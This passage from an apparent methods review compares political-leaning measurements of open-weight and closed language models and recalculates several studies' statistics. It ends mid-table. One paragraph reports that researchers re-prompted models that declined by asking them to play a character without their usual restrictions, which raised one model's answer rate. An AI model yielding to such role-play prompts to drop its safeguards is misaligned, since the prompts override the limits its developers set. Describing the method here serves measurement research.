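Debevc and colleagues went furthest in separating the effect of the model from the effect of how the questions were asked. They tested eight open-weight chat models, four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, in 14 languages, and varied the instructions, the introductory text, the order of the options and the answer labels (A to D or 1 to 4, for example). These combine into 13,440 possible prompts when the model isn't assigned a political role. They sampled 300 prompts for each model at each of three levels of numerical precision, balanced so that each language appeared about 21 times and each instruction about 60 times.

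The table shows their results alongside those of Röttger and colleagues. The figures are not strictly comparable because the wording rows compare two of ten phrasings, while the language row gives a typical shift.

| What differs | Models | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perceive" instead of "perspective" in the question | Mistral 7B | 2.4 left | 1.7 authoritarian |
| "State your opinion" instead of "perceive" | GPT-3.5 | 1.7 left | 2.5 libertarian |
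| Language | Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 | often 0.5 to 0.8 | often 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Writing an answer before choosing | Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 | 0.65 left (uncertain) | 0.72 libertarian (uncertain) |
| Reasoning and writing before choosing | Qwen 3 | 1.91 left | 1.54 libertarian |
| The model, with "perceive" used for both | Mistral 7B compared with GPT-3.5 | 4.5 left | 1.6 libertarian |

The two rows on writing before choosing are based on only 12 matching prompts per model, all in English. In a larger comparison within Qwen 3, turning on reasoning mode moved the economic score 0.33 points left on average but did not consistently shift the social score.

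The effect of answer format depends on whether the researcher corrects for it. A model that always picks the first option could be off by more than four points on the social axis, a larger error than any other in the table. Debevc and colleagues cancelled this error by averaging over reversed options and labels. After that, format still mattered, but less than language did. Precision mattered least for the larger models, which is relevant to open-weight models because people often run them at reduced precision to save memory.

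Changing the language shifted the scores but preserved their relative positions. In every language, a model told to answer as a left-libertarian scored closer to the left-libertarian corner than to the opposite one. Slovenian and Persian shifted scores by about as much as French or German. Debevc and colleagues interpret this as measurement drift rather than evidence that a model has separate politics for each language, although they varied only the language and never told the model which country the user was in.

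The larger models leaned left-libertarian and the smallest scored near the centre, but random answers also average out at the centre. To distinguish centrist answers from random ones, Debevc and colleagues calculated the share of each model's most probable answers to the test statements that were left-leaning or libertarian. A model whose answers don't depend on the statements would score 50%.

| Model | Economic answers pointing left | Social answers pointing libertarian | "Strongly" answers (economic, social) |
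|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% | 79%, 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% | 61%, 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to be centrist | 64% | 71% | 21%, 26% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% | 58%, 60% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% | 67%, 66% |

Gemma 3 1B gave mostly strong answers with no consistent political direction, so its central position reflects noise rather than moderate views. The largest Gemma and Qwen models differed from each other by only 4 percentage points on economics and 1 on social questions, far less than either differed from the smallest model in its own family. Someone comparing a small open-weight model with a large proprietary one could easily mistake this effect of size for an effect of openness.

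The centrist instruction instead made Gemma 3 27B choose milder options, but its answers to social questions took the same side as often as before. A developer could therefore move a model's coordinates closer to the centre by training it to avoid the word "strongly", without changing which side it takes.

### When a model skips questions

If a model answers only the less controversial questions on a political test, its score reflects its positions on those questions alone. Consider a hypothetical test with 20 statements, 12 on mild topics and 8 on heated ones. If they answered everything, two models would take the same positions, with 9 left-wing and 3 right-wing answers on the mild topics and 2 left-wing and 6 right-wing answers on the heated ones. The first model answers all 20, giving 11 left-wing and 9 right-wing answers, so its score is (11 − 9)/20, or 0.10 to the left. The second refuses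 the heated topics, so its score depends on how the researcher counts the refusals.

| Treatment of the 8 refusals | Second model's score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.50 left |
| Count them as neutral | 0.30 left |
| Assume they would all be left-wing | 0.70 left |
| Assume they would all be right-wing | 0.10 right |

Leaving the refusals out makes the second model look five times as left-wing as the first. The last two rows give the limits of the range that its answers allow, which fall on opposite sides of the centre. Readers can calculate these limits from published counts only if the researchers report how many statements each model answered.

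Forcing a model to choose an answer avoids missing answers but changes what the test measures. Röttger and colleagues argued that if a model would not normally take sides, the side it picks when forced is poor evidence of its politics. That argument seems right for a chatbot answering the public, but it is less persuasive for a model used to classify documents, because the instructions for that task usually demand a single label.

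Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, treated willingness to answer and political position as two separate quantities. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the traits of the test-takers and the properties of the questions together. For each statement, the probability that a model refuses is

P(refuse) = exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β))).

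Here θ is the model's general tendency to refuse, β is the value of θ at which the model is as likely to refuse as to answer, and α is how sharply the statement separates cautious models from forthcoming ones. The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the standard formula has a plus. With α = 1.5 and β = 0, a model with θ = 1 refuses 82% of the time, and one with θ = −1 refuses 18% of the time.

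A second calculation estimates the model's left-right position using only the statements the model answered. It gives more weight to statements that separate left from right well, and the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can count for more on one statement than on another. In the invented test, if nearly every model gives the left-wing answer to a mild statement, that answer would barely move a model's estimate, whereas a simple average would count it in full.

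Wachter and colleagues wrote 105 statements about American politics and collected 105 free-text replies to each from six models. These were GPT-3.5, the small open-weight Llama 3.2 1B, and a left-wing and a right-wing version of each, which they had fine-tuned and given partisan system prompts. Another model classified each reply as one of four levels of agreement or as a refusal. The original GPT-3.5 refused 92.55% of the time and the original Llama 55.02%, while no partisan version refused more than 12.56% of the time. When the original models did answer, both fell between their left-wing and right-wing versions.

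The researchers concluded that off-the-shelf models are less ideological than earlier studies had suggested. The refusal rates support this for GPT-3.5 in that setting, and they contrast sharply with the strong leaning that Faulborn and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5 using different prompts. The evidence on GPT-3.5's political position is much weaker, because at that refusal rate it gave usable answers to only about 8 of the 105 statements in an average run. Weighting the statements cannot recover the answers it would have given to the other 97 or so, especially if it tends to refuse when its answer would be one-sided. The study was a pilot with one original model of each kind, so it cannot show whether proprietary models refuse more than open-weight ones.

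### What a fair comparison holds constant

Researchers comparing an open-weight model with a proprietary one should give both the same statements, in the same languages, with the same system prompt or none. They should have either both models or neither reason before answering, and they should interpret both sets of answers the same way. Instructions about political stance matter most. Gemma 3 12B's economic score was −2.73 with no assigned role, +6.94 when Debevc and colleagues asked it to take a free-market role, and −7.42 when they asked for a Marxist one.

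Comparing the leanings of two models requires an average over many prompt wordings, with both models answering each one, because the same wording can push them in opposite directions. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, asking how the model "perceives" a statement gave the open-weight Mistral an economic score of −6.0, further left than the −3.6 it got with "perspective". The same word gave the proprietary GPT-3.5 a score of −1.5, further right than the −3.2 it got with "state your opinion". A study that used only "perceives" would have put Mistral 4.5 points to the left of GPT-3.5, while one that gave each model its other wording would have found a gap of 0.4. Neither figure is a good estimate of the difference.

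Repeating a test also reduces the effect of chance. If two models both answered at random, the gap between their economic scores after one test each would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If each model's score were averaged over 300 tests, the standard deviation would be about 0.16. Setting the randomness to zero is no substitute for repetition, since Debevc and colleagues found that it hides a model's uncertainty and makes its score more sensitive to the prompt.

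If a proprietary service always reasons before it answers, or adds hidden instructions, a researcher can only roughly match those conditions when testing an open-weight model. That mismatch alone could produce a gap of a point or less on the Political Compass.

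## Open and closed models compared on fixed-choice questions

Two research teams have compared open-weight and closed models on fixed-choice political questions and reached opposite conclusions. One team asked 43 models American survey questions and found little difference between open and closed models, but its result is too imprecise to rule out a large one. The other gave 26 models three orientation tests and found the closed models much more progressive on cultural questions. That finding rests on a faulty statistical test, but the scores the team published for each model support a smaller version of its claim.

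### American survey questions

*Unpacking Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an early version of the survey study, and *Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version. The team tested 30 open and 13 closed models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. The models came out between April 2023 and September 2024, so the results are out of date for current products.

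The 2024 version used 32 questions from Pew and the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. Nineteen covered sharply polarised topics. Two of these asked how the model would vote in the 2024 presidential election, three were about immigration, four were about abortion, and ten asked which party would better handle an issue such as crime or gun policy. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in random order. On the polarised topics, an answer favouring the Democrats scored +1, one favouring the Republicans scored −1, and a neutral answer scored 0.

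A plain average of these scores doesn't show how consistent a model is. Peng and colleagues therefore multiplied it by a weight based on the entropy, or spread, of the answers:

score = (D − R) × (1 − H / ln 3), where H = −(D ln D + R ln R + N ln N).

D, R and N are the shares of pro-Democrat, pro-Republican and neutral answers, and a share of zero adds nothing to H. The weight is 1 if a model always gives the same kind of answer and 0 if it splits its answers evenly three ways. With 7 pro-Democrat, 1 pro-Republican and 2 neutral answers, the average is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. H is 0.80, which is 73% of its maximum, so the weight is 0.27 and the final score is 0.6 × 0.27, or about 0.16.

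| Pro-Democrat, pro-Republican and neutral answers | Average | Entropy-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 2 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 6, 0, 4 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| 8, 2, 0 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

As a side effect, the weighting tends to make a decisive model look more partisan than a hesitant one with the same balance of answers. The model with 8 and 2 gave more Republican answers than the one with 7, 1 and 2, and their averages are the same, but it scores twice as high only because it never chose the neutral option.

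Most of the models favoured the Democrats. On the presidential questions, 26 of the 34 models with usable results preferred Joe Biden or Kamala Harris to Donald Trump, and 12 of them did so every time. Five preferred Trump. Peng and colleagues then sorted models into left-leaning, centre-left and centre-right groups. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Left-leaning | Centre-left | Centre-right |
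|---|---|---|---|
| Open (23 models) | 5 (22%) | 10 (43%) | 8 (35%) |
| Closed (11 models) | 3 (27%) | 5 (45%) | 3 (27%) |

The two rows are similar, and Peng and colleagues concluded that neither openness nor model size strongly predicts a model's behaviour.

### Why the null result is weak

That comparison includes only 11 closed models. The left-leaning share is about 6 percentage points higher among closed models, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 26 points lower to 37 points higher, so the data are compatible with no difference or with quite a large one in either direction. A study of this size would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if about 68% of closed models leaned left, compared with 22% of open ones.

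The team also ran a regression to estimate how closed status changes the odds of each leaning, after allowing for region and release date. The coefficient for closed status is 10.21 on a logarithmic scale for left-leaning rather than centre-right, which means that being closed multiplies those odds by about 27,000. The counts in the table give a multiple of 1.6. The coefficient is not statistically significant, and one this large usually means that the regression could not produce a reliable estimate, typically because some combination of region, openness and leaning contains no models.

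The regression tables are also inconsistent. Swapping the reference category should change only the sign of a coefficient, but the one comparing left-leaning with centre-left models is 9.98 in one direction and −10.53 in the other. The team ran similar regressions on how models engage with less partisan issues, and some of those coefficients are significant but no more believable. One is −35.26 for closed models being "social justice oriented" rather than showing "low engagement". The negative sign means this was less likely for closed models than for open ones, but the raw counts show the opposite, with a social-justice-to-low-engagement ratio of 2 to 1 for closed models and 3 to 8 for open models. Region and date could reverse the direction of a real effect, but they could hardly produce one that large.

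Unanswered questions also complicate the comparison. The open models gave usable answers 76% of the time and the closed models 45%, so the closed models' scores are based on fewer answers, possibly to less contentious questions. In the 2024 version, when a model gave no usable answer, the researchers asked again with a prompt telling it to play a character without its usual restrictions. This raised the response rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 49% to 98%. The combined procedure produced answers very similar to those from the ordinary prompt alone, but this similarity can't show how a model would have answered the questions it always declined.

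Peng and colleagues suggest that a developer's alignment strategy and institutional setting matter more than openness or size. That may be true, but they did not measure alignment strategy. Failing to find an effect of openness with 11 closed models is also not evidence for their explanation.

### Three orientation tests on 26 models

Sakhawat and colleagues audited newer models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Each model took the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8 Values ten times, and separately labelled news articles by political slant. The instructions described the tests as academic research and demanded a single answer code for each statement. For SapplyValues and 8 Values, they allowed the neutral option only when the model could not make a reasonable judgement. These instructions avoid most of the missing answers that occurred in the survey study, but they mean that the tests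 measure forced choices.

Twenty-five of the 26 models landed in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Compass, as most conversational models had in David Rozado's 2024 tests. (The paper gives the share as 96.3%, which is 26 out of 27, but it lists only 26 models.) The exception, Command R from the Canadian company Cohere, scored slightly on the authoritarian side.

The audit also shows that the Compass social axis has little to do with state authority. Across the models, its scores had a correlation of −0.64 with progressivism on SapplyValues but only 0.05 with authority. The negative sign is expected, since low Compass scores are libertarian. The two tests' economic scores had a correlation of 0.55. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had nearly the same Compass social scores, −5.8 and −6.1, but on the authority axis of SapplyValues Grok 4 scored −4.4, strongly favouring liberty, and GPT-5 scored +1.7. This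 is one of the largest disagreements in the data set, and it does not appear in the Compass results.

The main comparison uses the progressive axis of SapplyValues, on which closed models averaged 4.54 and open models 2.58. The difference is 12.5 times its standard error (t = 12.5), which would almost never happen by chance.

### Recalculating the gap

The published test treats every run as a separate piece of evidence, but the 110 observations in each group come from only 11 models, each run ten times. Llama 4 Maverick got exactly the same progressive score in all ten runs, so nine of them added no information about open models. Sakhawat and colleagues show elsewhere in the paper that runs of the same model tend to score alike, with the identity of the model explaining 91% of the variation on this axis.

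The figure of 110 runs per group is also odd, because the paper lists 13 open and 13 closed models, which should give 130. The published averages can be reproduced to three decimal places with 11 models per group, but only by counting the open-weight gpt-oss-120b as closed and the closed Mistral Medium 3 as open, and by leaving out Grok 4, Kimi K2, LongCat and MiniMax-01. The averages were almost certainly calculated this way, which removed the two most progressive open-weight models, Kimi K2 (5.13) and gpt-oss-120b (4.38), from the open group, but also removed Grok 4 (5.88) from the closed group.

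The table below recalculates the comparison from each model's published average. Some rows also correct the label of MiniMax-01 to open-weight. Except for the published figure, the t statistics don't assume equal variance in the two groups.

| What counts as one observation | Closed average | Open average | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test run, as published (110 and 110) | 4.54 | 2.58 | 12.5 |
| A model, same 22 models and grouping | 4.54 | 2.58 | 4.1 |
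| A model, all 26 with the listed labels (13 and 13) | 4.37 | 2.94 | 2.7 |
| A model, MiniMax-01 corrected (12 and 14) | 4.52 | 2.91 | 3.1 |
| A developer's closed or open models, listed labels (6 and 10) | 4.14 | 2.98 | 1.7 |
| A developer's closed or open models, MiniMax-01 corrected (5 and 11) | 4.46 | 2.94 | 2.3 |

The rows for developers matter because models from one company are not independent either. They probably share training data, staff and guidelines about good answers. Seven of the 13 models listed as closed come from OpenAI, so a test that counts every model equally is largely a test of OpenAI. Averaging each company's closed models into one value, and its open models into another, reduces t to 1.7 with the listed labels, which is well within the range of chance. Correcting the label for MiniMax-01 raises it to 2.3, roughly the conventional threshold for significance. Such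 a large change from one label shows how little data there is when companies, rather than runs, are the unit.

The other tests in the audit strengthen the case, at least for cultural questions. The next table shows the same recalculation for those tests, with MiniMax-01 counted as open. A positive t means the closed models were further left, more libertarian or more progressive.

| Test and axis | Closed average | Open average | t by model | t by developer |
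|---|---|---|---|---|
| SapplyValues, progressive | 4.52 | 2.91 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Political Compass, social (lower is libertarian) | −5.45 | −3.36 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 8 Values, societal progress | 69.6 | 61.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Political Compass, economic (lower is left) | −4.26 | −3.21 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| SapplyValues, economic (lower is left) | −2.46 | −2.01 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

With so few developers, t must exceed roughly 2.2 to 2.5, depending on the row, to be significant, and only the Compass social axis clearly does so. All three cultural measures show a difference in the same direction and come from different questionnaires, but they are not independent confirmations because the same models answered all of them. The audit probably found a real difference in cultural answers among these particular models, of about 1.6 points on SapplyValues rather than the published 2.0, but with far less certainty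 than t = 12.5 implies. It found no clear difference in economic answers, since the gap is small and disappears when each developer counts only once.

This also makes the two studies easier to reconcile. More than half of the polarised questions in the 2024 version of the survey study asked which party would handle an issue better, rather than asking for a view on religion or sexuality. The team also reduced each model's score to one of three categories, losing detail that mattered because the sample was small. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate difference in cultural progressivism. The two studies also tested different models, and the survey study would not have captured any gap that opened after September 2024.

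### The same developer on both sides

Comparing open and closed models from the same developer removes many of the differences between companies, but only OpenAI and Google have models of both kinds in the audit.

| Model | Weights | SapplyValues, progressive | Compass, social | 8 Values, societal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 4.38 | −3.49 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 5.19 | −6.07 | 72.9 |
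| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 5.31 | −5.78 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | Closed | 3.69 | −5.51 | 67.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 2.13 | −3.52 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 3.41 | −5.61 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 7.41 | −7.79 | 81.8 |

An open model can be compared with a closed one from the same company on the same test in 15 cases. The closed model is more progressive or more libertarian in 14 of them, with GPT-5 nano on SapplyValues the only exception.

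The size of the gap is much less consistent. On the progressive axis of SapplyValues, Google's two closed models average 5.41, which is 3.3 points above Gemma 3. OpenAI's seven closed models, including the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, average 4.42, almost the same as gpt-oss-120b. On the other two tests, however, OpenAI's closed models are clearly further from the centre than its open one.

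Comparing a company's open and closed models is better than comparing Llama with ChatGPT, but it doesn't isolate the effect of openness. Companies don't usually publish the weights of their best products, so their open and closed models also differ in size, training and purpose. Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlike Gemma 3, reasons before it answers, and the experiments on Qwen 3 suggest that reasoning alone can move a model's score to the left. There is also no obvious way that publishing a model's weights could change its answers. If openness matters, it must be through decisions that go with it, such as how much post-training a company gives a product that carries its name.

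Mistral Medium 3 is a closed model, but its progressive score of 2.78 is slightly below the average for open models. Its 8 Values score for societal progress, 59.9, is also below the open average. Mistral, a French company, is better known for its open-weight models, and Medium 3 scores much like the open models from other companies.

Google's results are less consistent in the older survey study. On the entropy-weighted score, the open Gemma 2 27B scored −0.39, on the Republican side, and the closed Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.80. But in the 2024 version, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open-weight Gemma 2 9B were the only two models that chose Trump every time they were asked how they would vote. Comparing those two models on the presidential questions alone would show no difference between them, and both would look firmly Republican.

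### Model size as a rival explanation

Developers of closed models rarely publish how large the models are, but their main products are probably larger than most models people download. If larger models lean further left, closed models could appear to lean left simply because of their size.

In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat questionnaire for Germany's 2025 federal election, in German and English. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The study included no closed models. Each statement scores 1 if the model's answer matches the party's, 0 if one answer is "yes" and the other "no", and one half if only one of them is "neutral". A model's agreement with a party is the average of these scores over all the statements.

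To reduce these agreement figures to a single number, they imagined a parliament in which each party holds seats in proportion to the model's agreement with it. They gave the parties positions according to where they sit in the real one, from −1 for Die Linke, through −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens and 0.5 for the CDU/CSU, to 1 for the AfD. The score θ is the average position of the seats:

θ = Σ(position × seats) / Σ(seats).

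With English statements, Llama 3 70B agreed 79.0% with Die Linke, 69.7% with both the SPD and the Greens, 38.2% with the CDU/CSU and 25.0% with the AfD. The numerator of θ is −79.0 − 34.9 + 0 + 19.1 + 25.0 = −69.8, and the denominator is the sum of the agreement figures, 281.6, so θ is about −0.25. Exler and colleagues report this as a left-leaning score of 25%. That is a bigger lean than it sounds, because even a party that the model mostly disagrees with gets seats, which compresses the scale.

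All seven models leaned left. Averaged over both languages, the score was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for those with 70 billion. Translating the statements changed a model's score by 3.5 percentage points on average, much less than the 13-point difference between the smallest and largest models.

With only two or three models in each size class, one unusual model can change the averages. Mistral 7B gave a neutral answer to all but three of the English statements, so it agreed about equally with every party and scored only about 4%. Without it, the average for the smallest models rises to about 12%, close to the 14% for the middle group. Comparisons within model families are more convincing. Scores recalculated from the published agreement figures rise from about 11% for the small version of Llama 2 to 19% for the large one, and from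 about 13% to 24% for Llama 3. Neutral answers from small models do not alone explain this pattern, because neither Llama 3 model gave any in English.

Debevc and colleagues found that the share of left-leaning economic answers rose with each step up in model size for both Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The two middle sizes scored 56% and 61% for Gemma, and 59% and 65% for Qwen. They caution that larger models are not necessarily more ideologically committed, and may simply respond to the statements more consistently. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a stronger left lean in larger models, and the most pronounced libertarian-left answers in English.

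The pattern is not universal. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) measured the slant of news summaries instead of questionnaire answers and found that the smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left while the largest shifted towards the centre-right. In the survey study, Yang and colleagues found that larger models favoured the Democrats more when asked which party would better handle an issue, but the trends with size were not always significant. The regressions with size are also not significant, and their coefficients run in the opposite direction. No regression includes both size and openness. Only 30 of the 43 models had a published size, and 30 were open, so the size analysis probably included no closed models.

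Model size could explain some of the gap in the 26-model audit, but scores did not consistently rise with size. OpenAI's smallest models scored lower than its full-size ones. GPT-4.1 nano had a progressive score of 1.72, compared with 4.78 for GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 nano was also well below GPT-5. But GPT-4.1 mini scored higher than the full GPT-4.1. Among the open models, Llama 3 8B scored 3.13 and Llama 3 70B scored 3.00. Qwen3 235B scored 2.35, only slightly higher than Gemma 3 27B, which is about a ninth of its size.

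Removing the obviously small models from both groups gives a rough check on whether size explains the gap. The closed average rises to 4.89 without the two nano models, and the open average rises to 3.10 without Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5 mini. The gap grows from 1.6 to 1.8 points, so size probably isn't the whole explanation. Size could still have an effect among the largest models, where the closed models' sizes are unknown. A proper test would need an open and a closed model of known and equal size, and none of these studies has such a pair.

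### Release date and country of origin

Release date is a weaker alternative explanation because the evidence conflicts. In the survey study, models released up to March 2024 averaged above 0.5 on the presidential questions. Later models averaged around 0.2, which means they still favoured the Democratic candidate, but less strongly. Exler and colleagues found the opposite trend with Llama, where the third generation scored 3 percentage points further left than the second. The two results concern different countries' politics, and the second comes from only two pairs of models from one company.

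In the audit, newer models did not differ much from older ones by the same developer. GPT-4o scored 4.97 on the progressive axis, and GPT-5, released more than a year later, scored 5.19. Meta's two Llama 3 models averaged 3.06, and its two Llama 4 models averaged 2.61. The paper's release dates are not reliable enough for a fuller analysis. For example, it lists gpt-oss-120b as a 2024 release, but OpenAI published it in August 2025.

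Country of origin does not seem to explain the gap between closed and open-weight models, even though 11 of the audit's 12 closed models are American and five of the 14 open-weight ones are Chinese. The gap is larger when only American models are compared. The 11 American closed models average 4.68 on the progressive axis and the eight American open-weight models average 2.68, a difference of 2.0 points. The five Chinese models average 3.33, which raises the open-weight average and narrows the overall gap.

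The survey study found regional differences. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral and higher scores favour the Democrats, American models averaged 0.58 on the polarised topics, Middle Eastern models 0.63, Chinese models 0.69 and European models 0.71. Exler and colleagues concluded that origin made no significant difference, after finding that DeepSeek's R1 32B and the American model s1 32B scored only 1.8 percentage points apart. That comparison is a poor test of origin, since both are further-trained versions of the same Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B.

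## Open and closed models compared on free-text answers

Chatbots usually answer political questions in a few sentences or paragraphs, so a model's written answers are closer to what users read than its choices on a questionnaire. On fixed-choice questions, closed models were probably more progressive than open ones on cultural topics. Studies of written answers include few open-weight models, and their results vary widely.

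### Three ways to score a written answer

A model asked whether the United States should abolish the death penalty might write three sentences about wrongful convictions and one about deterring murder.

A researcher can show people this answer next to another model's and ask which is slanted, and in which direction. Many readers would probably call this one left-leaning. Human judges notice tone and emphasis, but their ratings measure only perceived slant. They can rate a true statement as slanted because one party dislikes it, and different readers would give a different result.

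In a paired-prompt test like Anthropic's, a second model grades whether the first gives equal help with requests to argue for and against abolition. The first model could pass by writing two good essays and still favour abolition whenever a user asks an open question. The score also depends on the grading model's standard for equal help.

A reader can instead code which side's arguments appear. The answer above contains arguments from both sides, so it would count as balanced despite the ratio of three to one. The reader also has to decide which arguments belong to the left and which to the right.

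### How slanted the answers look to readers

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to judge the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). They collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, or 18 each, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Respondents saw two models' answers at a time. They said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias, as Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

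On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats perceived one in seven companies' models. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI, at four times Google's, and second strongest for xAI. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, where a minus sign means a slant towards the Democrats. It leaned towards the Democrats on 27 topics and neither way on three. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02. It leaned towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three and neither way on 21.

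Among developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek had the least slanted models. On average they were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, as were Google's, and much less slanted than the closed models from OpenAI and xAI. "Indistinguishable from neutral" means only that the data could not rule out a slant of zero. This result is more likely for a company with few models in the test, so DeepSeek's and Google's models may not have been equally balanced.

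Alibaba's Qwen, also open-weight, did worse on at least one question. It argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw the answer as left-leaning. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall contrasts this answer with one from Gemini that readers scored as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova that they scored as fairly right-leaning. One question isn't enough to rank Qwen, but this example and DeepSeek's average don't suggest that readers see open-weight models as sharing a distinct slant.

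When the team repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025, readers now rated Grok the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model they did not rate as noticeably left-leaning.

Perceived slant also depends on instructions. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and respondents, particularly Republicans, saw less slant. Tests of default answers are therefore a poor guide to how slanted a model will seem when it has been given careful instructions.

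The scores seem to reflect more than wording. *EconEvals* (2025) compared the scores of closed models from four companies with how those models traded efficiency against equality in economic decisions, and found that one helped predict the other.

### Equal help for opposed requests

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, is the best-known use of paired prompts. The requests are for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence, among other things, and some are worded the way a partisan user might put them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. Anthropic reports these scores for even-handedness:

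| Model | Weights | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 94% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 66% |

If the score is the share of pairs that passed, Llama 4 failed about 460 of the 1,350 pairs and Gemini about 40. This large gap doesn't show that Llama 4 leans left or right, because the score doesn't record which side got the worse answer. A model whose essays varied in quality roughly at random would also fail many pairs without favouring either side.

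Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, and according to Anthropic's appendix, GPT-5's even-handedness results differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for instance by saying only that the issue is complex. It also passed some pairs in which both replies were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Claude failed both kinds of pairs. Llama 4 would therefore presumably score above 66% with GPT-5 as the grader, though Claude's stricter grading seems closer to what the test is meant to measure.

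Even so, Llama 4 probably did badly by either grader's standard. The two graders' even-handedness scores had a correlation of 0.86 across models. Llama 4 accounts for almost 80% of the variation among the six published scores, so if the correlation covers those six, the correlation could hardly be that high unless GPT-5 also scored Llama 4 below average.

For individual pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that the models apply the instructions consistently. It doesn't show that the public would agree with them, and Hall objects that a model may share the slant it is supposed to detect. Hall's team found that models' ratings of political answers often diverged from Americans' own. (Hall discloses paid work for Meta, which makes Llama, on unrelated matters.)

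Models can detect more obvious partisanship. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared five models' scores for 250 news segments with human scores. The R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is a perfect match) was between 0.82 and 0.84 for the three closed models and about 0.75 for the open-weight Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. Recognising a partisan broadcast is presumably easier than telling which of two essays is slightly better argued.

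Anthropic also makes two of the six models, and its test gives credit for behaviour it trains Claude to show. Since early 2024 the company has rewarded Claude during training for traits such as explaining several perspectives without taking sides, and the Claude models in the test had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed. However, Anthropic's models came third and fourth, and the company published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could check the result. Llama 4 was the only open-weight model in the test, so the results can't show whether it is typical of such models. Running the same pairs on gpt-oss, Qwen and DeepSeek would be an inexpensive way to find out.

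### What models are willing to write

Refusals also limit what users can get from a model. If a model will write an essay against gun control but not one for it, analyzing its finished essays won't reveal the problem. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.1, 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and almost zero for Grok 4. But a model that refuses often may still acknowledge opposing views when it answers. Llama 4 did so in 31% of its answers, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 35% and more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best score for even-handedness.

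*LLMs as voting advice machines*, an ongoing project, covers more open-weight models. It tested whether 12 models would match voters to a party, and found that they mostly declined unless the fit was very strong. The four open-weight models refused 47% of the time on average, ranging from 29% for Qwen 3 14B to 57% for Llama 4 Scout. The eight closed models averaged 54% but ranged more widely, from 7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 92% for Gemini 3 Flash.

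The open-weight models did not share a party preference. Llama 4 Scout recommended the Democrats in 27.5% of its answers and the Republicans in 15.8%, and Mistral Large 3 had a similar imbalance. Qwen recommended the Republicans in 39.2% of its answers and the Democrats in 31.7%, while DeepSeek's model recommended the two parties about equally often. These splits do not by themselves show a political leaning, because the right recommendation depends on the voter.

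### One-sided arguments in 30 words

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions written by researchers to six models. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, a reporter coded whether each answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The models had to answer in 30 words, without personalisation. A Korean newspaper report by 문 (2026), *AI 정치성향, 챗GPT ‘좌편향’…제미나이만 ‘중립’*, adds that the Post asked for language a 14- or 15-year-old could follow and put each question five times to check for consistency. It gives the number of questions as 20, but the published percentages fit 30.

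| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
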